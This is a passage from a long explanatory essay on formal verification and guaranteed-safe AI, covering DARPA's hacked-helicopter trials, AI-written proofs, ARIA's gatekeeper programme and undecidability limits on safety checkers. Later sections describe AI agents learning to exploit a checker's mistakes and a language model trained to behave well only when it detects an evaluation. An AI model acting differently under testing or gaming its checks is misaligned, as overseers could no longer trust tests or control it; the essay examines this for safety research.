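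The researchers then replaced about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA (2025). They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language whose rules exclude memory errors that attackers commonly exploit, such as writing past the end of a list. Unlike the seL4 team, they did not prove each line correct, but they did prove that the quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. The red team spent six weeks on the new version and could not break in.

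The quadcopter provably obeys valid messages, even an order that would crash it into a tree, whereas the robot in the off-switch game works out whether obeying would help its owner.

This first success is weak evidence for the value of proof, because the original quadcopter had no security at all and ordinary precautions such as checking credentials would have stopped the takeover. The next round was a better test. The researchers ran seL4 on the computer that handled communications and gave it two partitions, one for the critical software and one for a camera application running on ordinary, unproved Linux. They then gave the red team full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded.

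After another six weeks, the red team had not found a way out of the partition. In one test, they attacked from inside it during a flight and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

In February 2017 the helicopter itself flew a mission near Mesa, Arizona, under attack from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. DARPA put two test pilots on board. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course without the safety pilot touching the controls. Fisher and colleagues add that neither kind of malware could drive the helicopter out of its permitted area, because a small proved program, a geofence, overrides the other software when the aircraft is about to leave.

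Boeing's engineers, who were not verification specialists, did most of the rebuilding. Hackers at the DEF CON conference tried to hack the quadcopter in August 2021 and also failed, according to Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers. DARPA wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet hacked the system. Collins Aerospace (2025) presented a first integration of seL4 into its software for autonomous aircraft.

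The geofence is close to the module Carey wanted, since it works whatever the rest of the system is doing. The isolation proof also holds whatever software is in the other partition. In principle, that software could be a neural network nobody understands, and seL4 would still isolate it from the off-switch code.

But isolation controls only which channels a component can use. The camera software could still send false data to the rest of the aircraft, so the designers needed another component to check that data. A home robot's AI must be able to move the arm and switch on the oven to be useful. seL4 could prevent the AI from disabling its off-switch, but the AI could still cook the cat using commands it is allowed to send.

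### What the proofs assumed

HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Klein and colleagues also assumed that nobody could guess the cryptographic keys, and they left radio jamming out of scope. Their proof that programs cannot read each other's secrets does not cover timing, so a program might still infer something from how long an operation takes. The argument that the parts together make the aircraft secure remained informal.

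Testing is still useful for checking whether such assumptions hold. Fisher and colleagues describe how John Regehr, a programming-languages researcher, tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were in a front end that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. In about six years of processor time, Regehr found no program that the proved part translated wrongly, whereas every other compiler he tested had bugs in the corresponding part.

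The specification can also be wrong, as the speed limiter's is. If the software requests a speed of −5000, the function returns −5000, which is below 1000, and the robot reverses across the kitchen at 5 metres per second. Adding the requirement limit(v) ≥ −1000 would rule this out. But a function that always returns 0 would still pass, and the robot would never move. The engineer also has to require that limit(v) = v whenever v is between −1000 and 1000.

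*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes four levels, with a gap between each and the next: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Verification closes the gap between specification and implementation. Faulty hardware is an example of a gap between implementation and reality, and the forgotten reverse gear is an example of a gap between what people want and the specification.

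### What happened when AI began writing the proofs

Writing proofs suits AI unusually well because nobody has to trust the AI, as they would if they asked a model whether its own code is safe. A language model can produce a hundred plausible but wrong proofs, and as long as the checker rejects them, they waste only computing time.

"Vericoding" means turning a formal specification into a program and a proof that the program meets it. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues published *A benchmark for vericoding* with 12,504 formal specifications. The models of the time solved 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Automatic solvers fill in much of the proof in Dafny and Verus, while Lean requires more of it to be written out.

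By May 2026, GPT-5.4 had solved 95.0% of 423 tasks from a Lean portion of the benchmark, with up to 50 calls to the model per task. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, let models search Lean's mathematical library, submit an attempt, read the resulting errors and try again.

The rise from 27% to 95% overstates how much the models improved, since Yao used a subset of the tasks and a more generous method. When Yao repeated the original method without extended reasoning, newer closed models from US companies did about as well as their predecessors. Much of the gain therefore came from giving the models tools and more attempts. This hardly matters to anyone who just wants a proof, because the number of attempts doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

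Benchmark tasks are small, but two projects later in 2026 were much larger. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026), one person directed five AI agents for five weeks, using ordinary consumer subscriptions. They produced a compiler, a small program for running several tasks at once, and a processor design that Hickey submitted for manufacture. Hickey read none of the proofs. In two weeks of the mathematical work, the Lean checker and the agents' reviews of one another caught about 250 errors, and no incorrect proof entered the record.

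In the design Hickey first submitted, only 288 of the chip's 902 one-bit storage elements came from designs checked in Lean. The agents wrote the code for the other 614 without such proofs. Hickey had also spent about fifteen years building formal reasoning systems, so the project doesn't show what an average programmer could do with the same subscriptions.

The larger project came in October, when Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The proofs total 180 million lines, which is 375 times the length of the seL4 correctness proof and an average of nearly 1.5 million lines per library. Length is a poor measure of a proof's strength, because machines can write needlessly long proofs, and proving certain security properties of a library doesn't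 prove that it does everything it should. But the proofs apply to the compiled code, which is what actually runs.

They also concern software that already existed. One of the main lessons Fisher and colleagues drew in 2017 was not to verify existing code, because experts would have to work out what it was meant to do. They also expected full proofs to remain too expensive for businesses such as web entertainment unless regulators, courts or insurers demanded them. Both judgements depended on the price of expert labour, much of which AI now does.

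### Writing down the right requirement

Automated proof is most useful where the specification is easy to write. "This program never reads outside its own memory" means the same thing for a music player and a helicopter, so people can write the requirement once and have AI prove it for thousands of programs. But most of what people want from software is particular to the program, so someone has to work out those requirements each time.

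Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. The first example in *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user wants [1, 2, 3, 4], with a single copy of each number, while another wants [1, 3, 4], without any number that occurred twice. An AI could write a perfect proof that its program follows one reading when the user meant the other.

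Lahiri proposes using AI to turn informal requests into formal specifications, and developing ways to check those specifications. They need not all be complete. The simplest are tests, which give the right output for a particular input. Contracts are conditions that the computer checks whenever the program runs, and stricter versions can be proved for all inputs. The most complete specifications are written in specialised languages, and software can generate the program from them. A system called 3DGen has used this approach to turn the written standards for 20 network formats into programs that provably read those formats correctly.

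A specification is sound if it allows correct results, and complete if it rules out incorrect ones. These two measures help to judge a specification before anyone writes the program. Lahiri illustrates them with a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong".

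Suppose the lists are [1, 2] and [2, 3], so the correct result is [2]. The specification allows [2], so it is sound on this test. To measure completeness, the computer replaces the correct result with wrong ones. The specification rules out [3], because 3 is not in the first list, but it allows the empty list, which has no elements that could break the rule. It therefore rules out one of the two wrong results and scores 1/2. A program that always returned an empty list could be proved to meet this specification. The corrected version rules out both wrong results by requiring an element to be in the result exactly when it is in both lists.

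The same method would have exposed the speed limiter that always returns 0, but only if somebody had written a test in which a request for 500 should produce 500. Exposing the reverse gear would have required somebody to think of testing a negative speed. As Lahiri says, only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct, and the tests have to come from someone who knows the right answers.

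A system called TiCoder therefore generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user about those inputs. If the task is to find the elements two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every candidate that keeps duplicates. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the approach relies on people recognising wrong answers, which is much easier than writing a complete requirement.

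Hickey tackled the same problem with a more formal process. Before any work began, the AI reviewed the objective for contradictions and omissions and interviewed Hickey about them, and his answers became the written requirements. No agent could later weaken a statement to make it easier to prove. Each finished proof came with a certificate, a simpler statement that Lean had checked follows from the full specification. A reader who finds everything they wanted in the certificate can safely skip the full specification. But a requirement that nobody thought of during the interview, such as the reverse gear, will be missing from the certificate too.

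Lahiri acknowledges that most results so far concern small, self-contained functions, and asks what such a requirement would mean for a machine-learning system. Russell proposes that a home robot infer the requirement from its owner's behaviour. A proof that it does so correctly would still need a formal model of that behaviour, and the proof checker could not detect an error in the model, just as it could not detect the missing reverse gear.

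## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and guarantees about the physical world

To prove how a robot will affect the people it lives with, an engineer needs a mathematical model of the home and everyone in it. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, launched a programme to show that AI could work under such guarantees. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent years on mathematical approaches to AI safety.

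ARIA set out to demonstrate AI doing valuable work where mistakes are dangerous, such as in electricity grids and clinical trials, with a proof limiting the risk. It hoped these examples would persuade others that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, a program that blocks any plan without a valid proof. By mid-2026, ARIA had cancelled two large parts of its original plan and turned to protecting software from hackers.

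### The gatekeeper's three parts

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, described the design behind the programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want AI to become safer the way bridges did. By their figures, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later brought the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade.

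The design has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Ideally, the public would help decide how much risk to allow.
- The verifier produces a certificate that the AI, or a particular plan it proposes, meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof for the speed limiter in the previous section needed no world model, because the specification covered only the number the function returned. The specification "the robot never falls down the stairs" is about what happens in the house, so a proof has to connect the robot's commands to their physical consequences.

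Steve Omohundro, another of the co-authors, explained how a gatekeeper would use these parts. The AI can do any calculations, but it has to supply a proof along with its plan. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes little time or computation, and carries out the plan only if the proof is valid. Nobody has to understand how the AI works, so it could be an ordinary neural network.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

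| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No measurable guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges follow their intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, compared with human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect | A standard set of tests |
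| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few simple properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules written by AI, with every part audited by people | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
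| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what the search has missed so far |
| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

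According to "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Different parts of a system can have different levels, so an engineer might model a robot's sensors rigorously but its owner only loosely. The highest levels may be unattainable, and a level 7 specification would have to state perfectly what people want, which King Midas failed to do when he made his wish.

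Dalrymple and colleagues suggest household robots as one application. They sketch a robot that cleans, tidies and fetches things without harming anyone, with a world model covering different home layouts and tasks. The sketch is only a few lines long and doesn't define harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest taking the specification from the assistance game, by proving within that model that the robot benefits its owner. This would bring Russell's programme into the framework, along with its difficulty in inferring preferences from behaviour. They acknowledge that most kinds of behavioural data, even in unlimited amounts, cannot identify a single reward function.

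### A certificate for a robot near the stairs

Suppose a home robot is three floor tiles from the top of a staircase and heading for its charger, which is ten tiles from the stairs. According to the world model, each move takes it one tile further from the stairs with probability 10/11, but its wheels slip with probability 1/11, leaving it one tile closer. The trip ends when the robot reaches the charger or falls.

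The certificate is a risk score for each position. At a distance of d tiles from the stairs, let the score be 10⁻ᵈ. This is 0.001 at three tiles, 0.01 at two, 0.1 at one, and 1 at the edge, where the robot falls. The checker has to confirm three things:

1. The score is never negative.
2. It is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. It is not expected to rise at any step.

From three tiles away, the expected score after the next move is 10/11 × 0.0001 + 1/11 × 0.01 = 0.001, the same as before the move. The same is true at every other position between the stairs and the charger.

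So the robot's average score never rises above 0.001, however many moves it makes. Because each fall counts as 1 and no score is negative, a chance of falling greater than 0.1% would push the average above 0.001. The chance of ever falling is therefore at most 0.1%, the same as the starting score.

A supermartingale is a score that is not expected to rise. Supermartingales for real machines are hard to find but much easier to check. ARIA's programme therefore aims to have AI train neural networks to serve as these scores and a small trusted program check them.

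Now suppose someone mops the floor, raising the chance of slipping to 1/5. From three tiles away, the expected score after the next move is 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.00208, so the third condition fails. The robot's true chance of falling is about 1.6%, sixteen times the certified limit. As with the braking proof, the mathematics is correct, but its assumption about the floor is false.

Anyone relying on the certificate therefore also needs to consider the chance that the world model is wrong. If there is a 5% chance that it omits something relevant, such as wet floors or a large dog, the proof sets no limit on the risk in that case, so the total risk could be as high as 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5.1%. A certificate a thousand times stronger would only reduce this to 5.0001%. The actual risk may be much lower, since most omissions won't cause a robot to fall down the stairs, but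 an engineer would need evidence from outside the proof to show that.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for model errors that can occur at any time. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan proved safe stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1% and each step lasts a minute, this lower bound is 94% for an hour but only 24% for a day. Among other measures, they suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

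### Modelling people and their surroundings

The best-known objection to the framework is that nobody can build a good enough world model. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), where she called Andrew Dickson's version one of the two most substantial critiques she knew of.

Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that engineers can connect symbols to the physical world only by approximation. Makers of self-driving cars have every reason to want a proof that their cars won't crash, but no car comes with one. Guarantees about living things are even harder to produce. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to someone would require simulating the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

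People's actions are also hard to model. Whether a chatbot's answer misleads anyone depends on who reads it, what they already believe and where they repost it. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people if it has the wrong caption.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate whether the temperature is 10 or 40. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way. The model would list everything a person might do, without predicting which they will do, and the proof would have to hold for every possibility.

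Suppose that, in the model, anyone in the kitchen can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The robot from the braking example needs at most 0.6 seconds and 0.35 metres to stop, and in that time a person can cover 1.2 metres. If it brakes whenever someone comes within 1.55 metres, it will stop before they touch, whatever the person does. But in a small kitchen it would hardly ever move while anyone was cooking.

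Nobody has a comparable list of everything a conversation might do to someone's beliefs. Ammann accepts that the approach is unpromising for chatbots and less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains. This restriction is sensible, but it leaves out much of what Russell wanted personal assistants and home robots to learn.

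A narrower specification can sometimes avoid the difficult modelling. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro answers critics who had objected that nobody could build a DNA synthesis machine that is provably unable to make a dangerous virus. He says a biosafety board could draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. This needs a model of the machine but not of the human body, though the board still has to get the list right.

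Ammann instead proposes checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This requires modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane, although it would also block some useful gene therapies. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

### Monitors, backups and tamper-proof hardware

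A run-time monitor can compare what happens with what the world model predicted, and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two differ. Ammann also describes a design in which the gatekeeper only has to prove that the backup could still rescue the situation after the next couple of steps, not that the main controller is safe.

For example, the home robot might have a sophisticated neural network for steering and a backup that only brakes. The backup needs 0.35 metres to stop the robot. If the gatekeeper checks ten times a second, the robot can travel up to 0.2 metres in two steps. So the network can steer freely while the stairs are at least 0.55 metres away, and the backup takes over if the robot gets closer.

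This design is useful because the proof doesn't depend on how the network works. But the backup still relies on an accurate estimate of how well the robot brakes, and a monitor may not detect that the floor is wet until the robot tries to stop. Some actions also have no safe fallback. Stopping a home robot doesn't help if it has already put the cat in the oven, and an assistant can't always recall an email it has sent.

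Hatfield-Dodds approved of monitoring, but said that anyone with a real guarantee would not need it. This goes too far, since a guarantee can depend on conditions that a monitor checks. But "guaranteed safe" suggests more than the framework can provide. Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI when asked why it matters. Ammann's own restriction to well-understood domains supports this complaint.

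Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark argue that there is no good alternative to proof, because a sufficiently capable AI will find and exploit any weakness that testers miss. Even the most intelligent machine, they say, cannot do something provably impossible. They propose starting with simple parts, such as sensors and memory chips, that provably meet their specifications and reveal any tampering. Engineers would then combine the parts, and their proofs, into larger systems.

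This is a good argument for using proofs wherever they are available, but it doesn't show that a proof is possible wherever one is needed. A proof that something can't happen also holds only for the model it is based on. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro want the proofs to cover those properties too.

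Dickson adds that customers cannot easily tell whether the machine they are using is the one the proof describes, especially if they only use it over the internet. Ammann's 2026 plan for the programme lists this among the problems that still need work.

Dalrymple and colleagues' boldest reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous must predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. This may be true, but the AI's knowledge could be spread across billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, and an auditor needs a model that people can read and check.

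### Planning for the worst plausible theory

Using many models at once can reduce the danger of relying on a wrong one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee whose members have different theories about the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, the true probability of harm can't be higher.

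A single eccentric member could then block everything, so the method ignores theories that the evidence has made very improbable. Suppose a robot is deciding whether to feed the cat some leftover stew. Onions are poisonous to cats, and the robot's program has three theories about the recipe. It began by giving each a probability of 1/3, and has since gathered some evidence:

| Theory | Current probability | Chance of harming the cat |
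|---|---|---|
| No onion | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| A little onion | 0.25 | 2% |
| A lot of onion | 0.05 | 60% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is about 3.6%. Bengio and colleagues instead rank the theories from most to least probable. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it, then use the highest estimate of harm among the theories they kept. With α = 0.1, the third theory fails because its probability, 0.05, is less than 0.1 × 1, and the highest remaining estimate is 2%. With α = 0.03, all three theories pass and the highest estimate is 60%.

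α determines how reliable the result is. For the bound to hold at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, α must be less than δ times the true theory's initial probability. To be 90% sure, the robot needs α to be below 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.033. It therefore has to consider the third theory and should leave the stew alone.

The proof relies on the same inequality as the staircase certificate. Here the score is 1 divided by the probability the program currently assigns to the true theory. Because the true theory generates the evidence, this score is not expected to rise. In the example it starts at 3, so the chance that it ever reaches 30 is at most 3/30, or 10%. Until it does, the true theory's probability stays above 1/30, which is enough to pass the test.

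Bengio and colleagues tried the method in a simulated game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns. High rewards were good, but the game "exploded" and ended if a reward exceeded a threshold. During play, the player had to learn the rule that set the rewards. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each safety filter.

With α close to 0, the filter rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but reward was low. With α close to 1, it allowed most actions and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed much like a filter that used the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore does not show that the more complicated method balances safety and usefulness better.

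Even a filter that knew the true rule often failed when it allowed any action with up to a 10% risk. If every action in a 25-turn game carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. A household gatekeeper that approves hundreds of actions a day would need a far stricter limit for each one.

The guarantee also requires the true theory to be among those the program considers. If there is a 5% chance that it isn't, the total risk could again be about 5%. The off-switch theorem had the same weakness.

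Bengio and colleagues also list several practical problems. A full theory of the world is too large to calculate with, so a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities. The network would make mistakes, which the AI proposing the actions might learn to exploit.

### From power grids to firewalls

Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the framework was less than a year old, and pointed out that ARIA was funding projects that should serve as tests.

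ARIA had divided the programme into tools, machine learning and applications. For machine learning, it planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit to develop AI that could carry out the gatekeeper workflow. It cancelled this track in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant.

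ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. That looks reasonable given the 180 million lines of proofs Claude wrote a year later. But those proofs were about software, and getting better at writing proofs does not by itself provide an accurate model of a power grid or a kitchen.

ARIA then dropped its planned second round of physical applications but let the first finish. The applications were meant to show that companies could release AI more safely through gatekeepers than through general-purpose chat. ARIA explained that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

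In May 2026, Ammann published a new plan for the programme in *Safeguarded AI*. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would focus on making society more resilient. It would start with cybersecurity and move on to physical systems as the tools improved.

None of these reasons shows that the mathematics failed. But the second round would have been a good test of Dickson's objection, because it would have used certified AI in the physical world.

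A first-round team led by the start-up HASH worked on pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified the most promising uses. By June 2026 it was working with companies to build and test products. This shows industry interest, but interviews and models don't show whether a certificate would be reliable in practice.

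Cybersecurity is a more natural starting point because the world model can be much smaller. An attacker who can only send data over a network can affect a system only through its code, and DARPA's helicopter programme had already shown that formally verified software can withstand such attacks. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, is now ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

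ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million. ARIA planned to fund three to six teams to build and verify software, and a separate team to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, the builders would work for six weeks, the attackers would have one week to break the results, and everyone would use the last week to review what happened and choose the next target.

ARIA included the attackers because a specification may be incomplete, and a description of possible attacks may omit some. Ammann nevertheless preferred proofs to finding and patching bugs one at a time. In a letter to potential applicants, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), she argued that AI that is better at finding bugs helps attackers about as much as defenders, and that defenders need time to install each fix.

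ARIA estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide. Even perfect software proofs would leave the remaining 60–70%, which includes attacks that trick employees into handing over their passwords. Proving that a system prevents those attacks would again require a model of people.

The first teams were due to start on 1 September 2026, but in early December ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still said that the successful applicants would be announced in the coming months, and invited further applications in quarterly batches. Theoretical work relevant to physical systems has continued. In September, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed active projects on certifying AI agents and on supermartingale certificates like the one for the staircase.

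## Theorems on what no safety checker can certify

A gatekeeper that runs only plans with valid proofs will sometimes refuse a safe plan. Better provers cannot fully prevent this, because of a limit on computation that Alan Turing discovered in 1936. Several papers applied this limit to AI in 2026, and some drew stronger conclusions than the mathematics supports. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows which safety rules a checker can and cannot certify, and what a gatekeeper can still guarantee.

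### Programs that wait for other programs

Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had written a function, halts(p, x), that always answered this correctly. They could then write:

```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True: pass    # run forever
```

When contrary runs on its own code, it runs forever if halts predicts that it will stop, and it stops if halts predicts that it will run forever. Either prediction is wrong, so nobody can write halts.

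The same difficulty affects safety. Suppose a home assistant writes this program, where the puzzle is some calculation that cannot itself operate the lock:

```
run(puzzle)
unlock_front_door()
```

A program could run a puzzle and unlock a door only if the puzzle stops, so the door stays locked exactly when the puzzle never stops. A checker that could always tell whether such programs were safe would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

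In 1953 Henry Rice proved a general version. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem covers only what a program does, not how its code is written. For example, a checker can easily confirm that a program's code never mentions unlock_front_door. If that command is the only way to operate the lock, no program that passes the check can unlock the door.

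### What evidence can settle

In Pérez-Acle's model, an AI assistant submits programs to a gatekeeper, which has one rulebook for what is allowed and another for what is forbidden. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The programming language can express any computation, and programs may use unlimited time and memory.
2. The rules concern only what an observer can see a program do.
3. Every verdict needs a certificate, which is a finite piece of evidence that a checking program can verify in finite time.

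For example, a certificate that a program unlocks the door could be the number of steps it takes to do so. The gatekeeper checks the certificate by running the program for that many steps.

Pérez-Acle considers three rules for a program p. B(p, t) means that p performs the forbidden action within t steps, Out(p, h) is everything p publishes when the secret is h, and A(p, n, t) means that p answers request n within t steps.

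| Rule | In symbols | Can certificates cover every program that obeys it? | Every program that breaks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | ∀t ¬B(p, t) | No | Yes |
| Never reveal the secret, 0 or 1 | Out(p, 0) = Out(p, 1) | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | ∀n ∃t A(p, n, t) | No | No |

Suppose every program that never stops had a certificate showing that it never stops. Then anyone could run a program while searching through all possible certificates, and eventually either the program would stop or a certificate would turn up. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so some programs that never stop have no certificate.

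Each "No" in the table then comes from a program built around a puzzle:

- A certificate that the door program is safe would also certify that its puzzle never stops.
- A program that runs the puzzle and then publishes the secret keeps the secret only if the puzzle never stops.
- Leaks can be just as hard to certify. Suppose a program publishes 0 at once if the secret is 0, but runs the puzzle before publishing 0 if the secret is 1. If the puzzle never stops, silence gives the secret away.
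- A program might respond to request n by running the puzzle for n steps, and answer only if it hasn't stopped. It answers every request only if the puzzle never stops.
- A program that runs the puzzle before answering anyone leaves every request unanswered if the puzzle never stops.

The puzzle can be ordinary. Pérez-Acle's example program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem when he wrote, is true. If someone proves the conjecture, a gatekeeper can accept this program, but the theorem guarantees that there will always be others it cannot certify.

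It also shows how to construct a safe program that a checker can't certify. For any checker that never certifies an unsafe program, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and unlocks the door if it finds one. The checker can't certify this program, because the program would then unlock the door and be unsafe. The search therefore never ends, the door stays locked, and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the checker, so adding more rules to the checker doesn't remove the problem.

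### Time limits and ordinary programs

Real computers have limited time and memory, which makes these questions answerable in principle. If programs may run for only T steps, a checker can run each one for T steps and see what happens. But a program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes well before the limit, the program has time to do this, and the prediction is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore sometimes take about T steps.

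A machine with 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states. If a checker had to work through that many steps at a billion per second, it would need 40 trillion years.

Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any program length. He then wrote programs to defeat eight checkers, and only the checker that used the whole time limit judged them correctly.

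An AI agent's code is neither random nor usually designed to fool a checker. But if training rewards an agent for getting its programs accepted, the agent may learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. The results on random programs are therefore weak evidence that short tests would be enough.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

A safety certificate for a program may not cover the program after it modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns program x into its successor Φ(x). He uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) have the same safety status, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. The proof requires that programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike, and that Φ changes the safety status of some programs but not others.

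The theorem doesn't support his conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. It concerns an algorithm that works for every program, while an engineer may need to certify only one system. Suppose a home robot updates its map of the house every night but never changes its speed limiter, which has been proved to work. The robot's behaviour can keep changing forever, and a single proof covers the speed of every version.

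Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because it would have to be just as capable and would be just as hard to certify. This is a serious objection to relying on the supervisor's judgement, but a proof checker can be much simpler than the AI whose proofs it checks, provided it is allowed to reject programs that come without a proof.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) also shows that no procedure can always find an improvement in a set of proposals that contains one, even though this looks like an easier task. The code that generates the proposals can make their quality depend on the procedure's decision. Like Pérez-Acle's programs, the code used in the proof is built to defeat a particular procedure.

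### Models that behave differently when tested

The theorems so far assume that the checker can read the code, and the difficulty is calculating what the code will do. Developers judge large neural networks mostly by testing them, which creates a separate problem. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved that tests cannot identify what a model is pursuing if testers see only finitely many situations, models can respond to clues that they are being tested, and two possible models would behave identically in the tests but differently elsewhere.

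The proof starts with two models that are equally likely to give each answer in the tests. Their test results have the same distribution, so no score based on those results can tell the models apart. The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that two such models exist, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as conditional on that assumption. Experiments are needed to find out how often training produces such models.

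In one illustration, an agent must cross a grid without stepping in lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half the layouts in real use do. An agent passes every test if it takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and to behave differently when the signs were only implicit. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not that it usually does.

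He also derived a limit on how much behaviour can change:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour between testing and real use. I measures how much the model's input reveals about whether it is being tested. If the input reveals nothing, V is zero. But if I is 0.02, in natural units, the probability of a dangerous action could still differ by up to 20 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, testers would have to reduce I to 0.00005. More realistic tests therefore help, but a strong guarantee requires tests that a model can hardly distinguish from real use.

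### Refusing what cannot be proved

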